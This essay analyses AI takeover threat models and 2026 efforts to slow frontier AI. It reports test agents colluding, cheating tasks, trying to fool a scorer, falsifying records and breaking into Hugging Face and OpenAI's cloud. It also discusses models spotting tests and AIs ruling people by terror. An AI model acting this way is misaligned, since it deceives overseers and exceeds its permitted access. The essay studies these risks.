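Readers of Kokotajlo's talk asked why, if each conquest makes the next one easier, nobody has conquered the whole world. One argued that large premodern empires usually stopped growing at around 60 million people, and that the Mongols, who went well beyond this, split within a generation. Kokotajlo replied that empires would hardly exist if ruling territory usually cost more than it yielded, but he accepted that distance and language make large empires harder to hold together. AI systems would have much less trouble than empires with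 distance and language, but more trouble with supplies.

Suppose AIs had seized power, but people had a 2 per cent chance each month of taking it back, for example by cutting off the electricity. The AIs would have only a 9 per cent chance of still being in power after ten years. If people's monthly chance were 0.2 per cent, the AIs' chance would be 79 per cent. An AI that would need human-run power stations for another ten years would therefore have to keep people's chance of retaking power extremely low every month, which might take greater ability than the original seizure.

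Defenders would also have AI, along with armies, police and physical access to the data centres. An attacking AI's success would depend on how far ahead it was of the systems defending against it, and a lead of a few months might not be enough. The defending systems would offer little protection if they were copies of the attacker or shared its goals.

Having several rival AIs could also make an attempt to seize control happen sooner. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* points out that an AI faction grows stronger by waiting but risks letting another faction strike first, so a faction that could count on human supporters might move early. An early attempt would probably be easier to defeat, but it could still harm the people caught up in it.

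### Kaplan's objection

Jerry Kaplan, an entrepreneur and author who lectures at Stanford, doubts that AI would seek control. In a 2026 interview with Yascha Mounk, he called AI's threat to human existence "a made-up risk" that people take seriously mainly because of science fiction, and he ranked it with an alien landing. He has argued that something like artificial general intelligence may already exist, but he regards AI systems as products with no goals of their own. He does think they can do great damage if companies test them badly.

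Kaplan blames the Hugging Face break-in in July on a "badly designed" test by OpenAI, and says the thousand agents involved were one program running many times in parallel. The criticism of OpenAI is fair, but it isn't very reassuring about AI, because copies of one program may cooperate more easily than a thousand separately trained systems would. A program also doesn't need wishes or intentions in the human sense to keep pursuing whatever its training rewarded, including in ways its developers had tried to prevent.

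Kaplan's argument is about motives, so it doesn't affect the comparison of abilities. If he is right, no AI would attempt a takeover alone, but a person could still want to use AI to seize power, and then it would matter if a few abilities were enough. The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence Is a Fairy Tale, But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, also plays down the larger danger, and takes the same break-in as a sign of "more cyber mayhem than catastrophic risk" in the near future. That is a reasonable forecast for systems like today's, but it is little evidence about systems several generations more capable.

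### Ruling people without replacing them

Rulers have rarely been able to do their subjects' work. After the conquest, the Spanish left many local rulers in place and kept the existing systems of tribute and forced labour. Cotra's suggestion in Planned Obsolescence that AIs could hold power while people still did key physical tasks therefore has many human precedents. In that scenario, humans would lose control well before AI outperformed them in production.

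People could in principle end such a regime by refusing to work. But enough of them would have to refuse at once, the first to refuse would run the greatest risk, and everyone would suffer if the power went off. Still, AI rulers would be more vulnerable than Spanish ones, because data centres need a constant supply of electricity, while a governor could survive a month without tribute.

That weakness could make AI rule harsher. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors* argues that AIs which still needed human cooperation might rely on terror, as Cortés did, whereas an AI that could easily overpower everyone would not need to. So if AIs depend on human labour, people have some leverage, but the AIs also have a reason to frighten them out of using it.

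It might not be obvious when humans had lost control in this way. If millions of workers could stop the AIs by acting together but never managed to, people could reasonably disagree about who was in charge. This is partly why Cotra prefers to forecast self-sufficiency, which she finds easier to define than takeover. But there would probably also be a period when it was unclear whether AIs were self-sufficient. Robots would be doing most of the work, nobody would know how replaceable the last human workers were, and neither side could be sure that a strike would succeed.

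Cotra concludes from this that an AI trying to take over soon would have to make itself less dependent on people, and that people could watch for signs of that.

### Uneven abilities in 2026

Events in 2026 partly test whether dangerous abilities arrive before broad economic change. In April, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release generally, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen sets of hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a software flaw. On the combined results, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

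Epoch AI was less sure that the model was much better at finding flaws in the first place. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations in May was 262 per cent above its 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered partners up to $100 million of free use, so the rise may be due more to increased searching than to a more capable model. In curl, one of the most heavily checked pieces of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw.

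The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own tests, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated attacks that require many steps. The institute could not determine whether the model could do much against well-defended systems, according to the journalist Tom Quinn. Models have improved since then. OpenAI's launch page for *GPT-6 Astra* reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, one of the tests Epoch AI used, so the test can no longer measure further progress.

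Meanwhile, AI had barely changed how much most people produce. By February, GPT-5.2 had matched industry experts on GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of realistic tasks from a wide range of jobs. Yet the economic effects "remain muted", according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026). The essay attributes this to benchmark tasks having to be tidy and self-contained, unlike real work. When AI takes over one task, people also tend to spend their time on the next thing it can't do. One AI agent tested in the essay copied an article into a publishing website but made up the footnotes.

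Nine months later the effects were still small. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying rise in share prices. Those gains come from spending prompted by AI, and would have appeared even if the finished data centres did nothing useful. Furman, an economist, thinks AI is also starting to raise productivity, but calls the signs "debatable and not large". Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper mostly completed in June, also found small effects on productivity and jobs. Most firms were using AI lightly or not at all.

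So AI made a large jump in at least one dangerous ability while its contribution to productivity was hard to detect. This is evidence against the idea that we can rely on economic growth to warn us of each new danger, but it is much weaker evidence that AI could take control.

If job benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do at work, hacking benchmarks may exaggerate what it can do to a real target. The exaggeration is probably smaller, because an exploit either works or doesn't, and ExploitBench uses real flaws. But the test gives the AI a description of each flaw, and no security team is watching. Defenders also benefit from this ability, and in this case they got the model first.

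Robots are improving quickly from a low level. On RoboDojo, a test in which AI controls a simulated two-armed robot, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent in November, compared with 27.6 per cent for its predecessor, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes Anthropic as saying that the model used real robots to solve a puzzle cube and unscrew a bottle cap, and that its skills extend to tasks it was never explicitly trained to do. This supports Cotra's view that better AI could make existing robots useful. If this progress continued, AIs that seized power early would depend on human labour for less time. But these tasks are much simpler than running a power station, and the simulated test doesn't account for wear on real robots.

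The evidence is thinnest for the abilities that mattered most to Cortés. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" an artificial general intelligence, using a definition that covers intellectual tasks done on a computer. It deliberately excludes the physical world and dealing with other people, and a takeover would depend heavily on both.

Long-range planning is harder to judge. The research agents in the Princeton-based experiment gave up their most ambitious aims within a day. Newer models can keep going for longer. Hindustan Times reports that Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and built a working operating system from an empty folder. However, an AI seizing control would have to carry out its plan while people tried to stop it, which Fable 5.2 did not have to do.

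## Whether public alarm would bring a halt in time

Even if AI needed only a few abilities to seize control, people could still prevent it by halting frontier development, which means stopping or sharply slowing work on the most advanced systems. Public alarm can help bring about a halt, but the halt must take effect before the point of no return. If people become alarmed in year *A*, governments or companies take *d* years to act, and the action takes *e* years to work in the data centres, then *A* + *d* + *e* must be earlier than that point.

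If the economy changes first, *A* should come early, because people who lose their jobs to AI would notice the change without an expert's help and have a strong reason to vote for a response. But they would be alarmed about their incomes, and a government could respond with payments while leaving AI companies alone. A halt might also be expensive by then, because people would have come to rely on what AI produced.

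If humans lose control of AI before it surpasses them economically, the only warnings may be incidents at AI companies and the testimony of people who work there, and politicians can dismiss both. After several AI researchers warned in September 2026 of human extinction, President Trump called the predictions "a hoax", according to The Week's *Tech leaders, lawmakers call for AI slowdown*. If AI surpasses humans economically first, the warning could be 20 per cent unemployment, which no president could call a hoax.

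### What a delay costs

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies setting the pace that politicians have to match. METR estimates that the length of task AI can handle doubles every 3.6 months, so AI could become much more capable during a political delay. The table starts from November's figure of 27 hours and assumes that the trend continues.

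| Delay | Growth in task length | Tasks AI could then complete half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 6 working days |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 2 working weeks |
| 12 months | 10 times | 7 working weeks |
| 24 months | 100 times | 16 months of work |

Nobody knows how long a task an AI would have to manage before it could take over, and task length is only a rough guide to that ability. But the table shows how early a warning has to come to be useful. If an incident frightens people when AI can handle tasks a tenth of the dangerous length, they have a year to act. If AI can already handle tasks a third of that length, they have less than six months. They have less time still if AI research speeds up, as Christiano fears.

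### The Hugging Face break-in

The best test so far of how people react to such a warning began in July 2026, when OpenAI was checking how well its models could exploit software flaws. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on six days that Cotra and Hjalmar Wijk of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent at OpenAI, studying messages and records from the AI agents involved.

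OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Some had tasks that were impossible because the test had faults its designers hadn't noticed. Those agents looked for ways to cheat, found traces of other agents in a shared software store, and turned part of the store into a message board. Over five days, about 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

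To pass, each agent had to retrieve a secret code from the system it was attacking. Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the codes without doing the tasks. But they believed an automated scorer would read the records of their work and disqualify them, so they looked for ways to fool the scorer or change the records. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never set up the check the agents expected, and the generated codes would have been enough to pass.

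The agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the records METR evaluated. METR's account is incomplete because the records were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details, although METR says where it thinks any removal mattered. The investigation did not cover the earlier incidents or the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. In that intrusion, the agents gained administrator-level access to part of the company's cloud infrastructure, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

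OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models were running with reduced safeguards and that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible. The break-in is therefore weaker evidence about the products people use than about what can happen inside a laboratory, where Christiano and Kokotajlo expect humans to lose control.

News of the breach also took time to reach the public. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) dates the activity that led up to the breach to May, two months before the attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI told the public on 21 July, so people outside the company could not have become alarmed before then.

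In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra calls the July attack a major warning shot that could be the last one. Kokotajlo warns in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that more capable AIs might hide their misalignment. The agents in the July attack tried to deceive a scorer but left tens of thousands of messages for investigators to read, and more capable agents might leave no such record.

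### From alarm to proposals

People inside the industry reacted first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after OpenAI disclosed it, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* reports that the signatories included chief executives and chief scientists.

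The statement asked the US government to support international work on the tools that a slowdown would need, which the world "currently lacks" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but it did not ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI's statement, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, put the need for a slower pace "at some point in the future". Some signatories had doubts about slowing down even then. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

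Public attention grew much faster in September, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a post that got more than 172 million views, according to The Week. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October, Digital Market Reports wrote. So testimony from insiders can reach a large audience without any visible change in the economy.

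Within days of Coxon's resignation, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower AI progress. He gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the Hugging Face agents had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He worried that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

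The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported slowing down. The US government mostly did not. According to The Week, House speaker Mike Johnson said industries can regulate themselves, and Vice President JD Vance told anyone building Frankenstein to stop. Both left the matter to the companies, but Amodei had written that companies would need government support for some kinds of coordination because the law makes it difficult for them to coordinate by themselves.

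China rejected the call as well. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* quotes a foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition". Amodei's essay had made this response more likely. It proposed slowing down together, but it also included a plan to stay ahead of China and said that a Chinese lead in AI would put the United States and the world in grave danger.

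By November people were trying the courts and international diplomacy. Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued five developers to block further work on the most advanced models, according to *Claims Journal*. California sued OpenAI over the break-in, which the state called a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. A judge could order a halt without waiting for Congress, but the order would come in time only if the case moved unusually fast.

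On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. His office said that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, incident reporting and independent checks. If leaders signed it at the end of 2027, the length of tasks AI can complete would have grown more than tenfold by then at METR's rate, and countries would still have to put the agreement into effect.

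Most Americans would probably welcome some slowdown in AI. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, says that two-thirds of them, across the political spectrum, think AI is moving too fast. But people can tell a pollster this without caring enough to change their vote, and their answer doesn't show whether they are worried about AI takeover, their jobs or their children's schoolwork.

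### What actually slowed

Companies and officials did hold back some AI work in 2026, though not all of it because of the break-in.

| Action | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| US export controls | All access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Several weeks |
| US officials' concerns about GPT-5.6 | Full release of the model | An unstated delay, then restricted tiers |
| OpenAI's pause after the break-in | Reinforcement learning for models it planned to release | Two weeks |
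| OpenAI's hold on its largest planned training run | The run itself, while smaller tests came first | A few weeks |
| OpenAI's alignment tests of GPT-6.1 Astra | That model's planned October release | Shelved |

OpenAI paused only "some aspects" of training, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* (2026) also notes that the pause was narrow. It lasted two weeks, about an eighth of METR's doubling time.

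The strongest intervention was the government's ban in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. Liron Shapira, in *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, calls the ban badly run and badly justified, but welcomes it because it showed that the government can stop an AI company. He is right about that, but officials acted because of what the models could do, before the public was especially alarmed, and the ban kept customers from using the models without stopping Anthropic from developing new ones. Prakash Narayanan, debating Shapira, worried that such improvised controls look selective and make companies distrust the government. That could make a later halt harder to arrange.

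Rodriguez writes that outside testers told OpenAI they could not tell whether a predecessor of GPT-6.1 Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI released it anyway. Reuters reported in September that the company then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of its alignment standards. By mid-November, OpenAI had released the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra. So a company can stop a particular model within weeks, but its overall pace may hardly change.

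Amodei has never asked for a halt. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting", and in his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls a pause both infeasible and undesirable. He thinks a pause would let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay large benefits, and he believes careful companies can build AI safely. The essay outlines possible laws, including speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He also credits the White House with steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, and says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators.

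Companies and governments made these useful preparations within about four months of the attack, but none of the preparations yet limits how fast AI improves. At METR's rate, the length of tasks AI can complete would have more than doubled in those four months.

### Slowing now or waiting

Christiano wants companies to slow down immediately because he doubts that they could do so later. In an interview with Patel, he said that companies' security is too weak for them to hold back a dangerous model safely. Someone could steal the model or the methods used to build it, and the company would then have to choose between continuing and letting the thief go ahead alone.

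If a company held back a model for six months and faced a hypothetical 10 per cent chance of theft each month, the chance of the model being stolen in that time would be 47 per cent. With a 1 per cent monthly chance, it would be 6 per cent. Better security would therefore make a later pause much more useful, and Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they have better security.

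He also warns that an AI could recruit human allies and play groups with conflicting goals against each other (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If a government took drastic action against AI, he thinks ordinary people might not know whether they were watching a rogue AI, a power grab by the government or an abuse by a technology company. Some might reasonably resist the shutdown, given what they knew.

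Only this second argument requires an AI that wants to resist. The argument about theft applies even to a perfectly obedient model, which would still be worth stealing, and its theft would still leave the developer unable to wait. So even someone who thinks misalignment is unlikely has a reason to want better security before the next large advance.

According to Gibbs, Christiano describes the slowdown he wants as "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models". People would keep the AI they already have. He fears AI could go from having moderate effects to having superhuman ability in a few months, which would leave companies and governments too little time to start building the means to stop it.

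Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. His debate with Kokotajlo appeared on Patel's podcast under the line "If we pause now, people still won't understand what's at stake". The worry is reasonable because a pause that most people saw no need for might collapse and make the next one harder to achieve. Erdil also thinks an intelligence explosion is unlikely within three years, which would probably give people time to see more of what AI can do.

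Amodei's September essay shows how waiting can make a pause more valuable. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying misalignment in the models of that time would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn far more from them. He thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. By the same reasoning, the models of 2029 might be even better to study, but people might no longer be able to study them by then.

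In the debate with Erdil, Kokotajlo told Patel that humans will probably lose control within a couple of years unless AI companies slow down substantially. He had also told 80,000 Hours that a short pause at the last moment wouldn't be enough, because developers would probably have to stop several times on the way to superintelligence, and sometimes restart training with a different design. They could not find every fault by testing, because some would show only when it was too late. He expects the work to take more than a year, and perhaps more than a decade if humans had to do it alone.

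Different estimates of the odds explain much of this disagreement. If waiting three years carries a probability *q* of missing the chance to pause altogether, waiting makes sense only if a later pause is worth at least 1/(1 − *q*) times as much as one now. That is 1.2 times as much if *q* is 15 per cent, the middle of Erdil's range of 10 to 20 per cent, and 2.2 times as much if *q* is 55 per cent, which is close to Kokotajlo's view. This calculation treats every intelligence explosion as a missed chance, although people might manage to halt one after it began. Christiano's arguments about theft and confusion are reasons to doubt that they would.

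A misaligned AI might act early if it expected a halt, so a government that announced a pause a year ahead might be less safe than one that paused immediately.

Some people oppose a pause because they think it might never end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that AI progress depends on a surge of investment, and that a pause would scare investors away and be difficult to reverse. The writer considers never building superintelligence worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is like a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people are unlikely to forget about it.

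Grace has the better argument about whether a pause would be permanent, because someone will probably want to restart AI development whenever the money and chips are available. wolajacy may still be right that a pause would last longer than its supporters planned. But if AI progress depends so heavily on investors' confidence, a halt should also be easier to enforce than people fear, since a secret project would have to do without most of the investors' money.

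### AI 2040 as a choice of order

In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project, which earlier published *AI 2027*, sets out a "Plan A" for how governments should handle the transition. It calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, and AI transforms the economy in the meantime.

The plan puts economic change before any AI that humans could not control. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that it would be much better if AI companies automated other people's jobs first and their own last, but they are doing the opposite. Under the plan, governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions and let ordinary progress continue until the mid-2030s. They would then hold AI at roughly the level at which it outperforms top human experts, while researchers and those AIs worked on making superintelligence safe. If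 that work failed, governments could extend the pause indefinitely.

In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85 per cent a year by 2032–33, and governments limit later growth to one doubling a year by restricting and trading the right to use computing power. Few people would experience this limit as a slowdown, because an economy that doubles every year grows 128-fold in seven years. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, and the rest live on a citizens' dividend.

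Three other measures are meant to keep humans in charge. Companies would publish how they train their models, so that outsiders could look for dangerous methods and hidden biases. Several companies in several countries could reach the same level, so that no one group had a monopoly on expert AIs. And if the agreement collapsed, governments would destroy the computing power built since it began, which would prevent a sudden race with far more chips than before. Each country might give its rival an off switch for its new data centres, or build them on foreign soil where the rival could destroy them without starting a war.

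The plan reduces the risk of a sudden takeover, but it leaves 92 per cent of people without paid work, which creates the conditions that Kulveit and colleagues warn about. Kokotajlo acknowledges this danger and says governments may care less about citizens who are "just mouths to feed". The dividend and the spread of AI among many companies would help, but only as long as someone could make the government keep paying.

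Reversing the process would also become more disruptive every year. Kokotajlo says computing power could grow tenfold or even a hundredfold during the agreement. If it grew a hundredfold, destroying everything new would remove 99 per cent of it, along with the work it was doing for people who no longer had jobs. The severity of this threat might deter cheating, but it might also make a government hesitate to carry it out.

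The plan also requires people to become alarmed before economic changes give them much reason to be. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that in the story, repeated shocks from new AI abilities convince the US government in the late 2020s that events are getting out of control, and the decision comes in 2028 or 2029. If companies fully automate AI research in 2027, which Kokotajlo now thinks is slightly more likely than not, the decision in his own scenario may come too late.

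He doesn't claim that success is likely. The plan puts the chance that it, or something similar, will happen at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at about 15 per cent even if it does. Together, these figures imply a 4 to 17 per cent chance that governments adopt the plan and avoid catastrophe.

### Verification, rivalry and enforcement

Any agreement to slow down depends on each side being able to check what the other is doing. According to 80,000 Hours, Plan A's supporters think this is feasible because about 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion and add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre.

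Shapira reports in *"AI Chernobyl" Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause* that Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security firm Gladstone AI, says the technology to verify a Chinese slowdown with confidence does not exist today. This is roughly consistent with Kokotajlo's position, since he is asking engineers to build and test the devices now. But if alarm came before they had finished, governments might agree to stop and have no way to show that they had stopped.

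Plan A argues that a secret project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the public ones. But once the public projects had paused at expert level, a secret project would only have to keep going to catch up. It could read all the published research, and it would not have to obey the ban on intelligence explosions. If the world's computing power grew a hundredfold and 1 per cent of it stayed hidden, the hidden chips would have as much computing power as the whole world had at the start of the agreement. Inspectors would therefore have to get better at finding chips as the number of chips grew.

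A pause would be harder to enforce if researchers discovered how to train AI with far less computing power. Governments can monitor a few hundred huge buildings, but they would struggle to monitor every small cluster of chips and every researcher with a good idea. At a November conference, Dan Hendrycks, co-author of *Superintelligence Strategy*, called for a pause, and the entrepreneur Max Hodak then said a ban on AI training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AGI panel*). Hodak's objection is weak while frontier training needs enormous data centres, but it would become much stronger if that changed. A longer pause gives researchers more time to find such a method.

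Rivalry may prevent any agreement. According to TechRadar, Trump argues that the United States leads China and would lose its lead by slowing down. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it, since Chinese progress mostly follows American progress and would slow too. China would probably still narrow the gap while America waited, so this would work better for a short slowdown than a long one. But the lead is worth less than Trump assumes if Christiano is right about how easily China could steal American models.

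Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, told Tom Reed that fewer than ten people could bring about a slowdown if they agreed to it. They include the heads of the main AI companies and the leaders of a couple of countries. But company heads want to slow down only if their rivals do. Rodriguez writes that OpenAI's safety rules allow it to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections.

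Harris thinks a formal treaty is hopeless because the US Senate would have to approve it. He expects Trump and China's leader, Xi Jinping, to make a deal directly with each other after an AI causes a catastrophe. In his example, 93 million people lose electricity for a month and two million die. Such a disaster would probably produce alarm and a decision within days, much faster than anything that followed the Hugging Face break-in.

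But an AI able to cause that much damage would be far more dangerous than July's agents and perhaps only a few months from being able to take over. Amodei notes that people can easily dismiss the break-in because nobody was hurt. If governments will act only after mass deaths, they may by then be unable to stop the AI that caused them.
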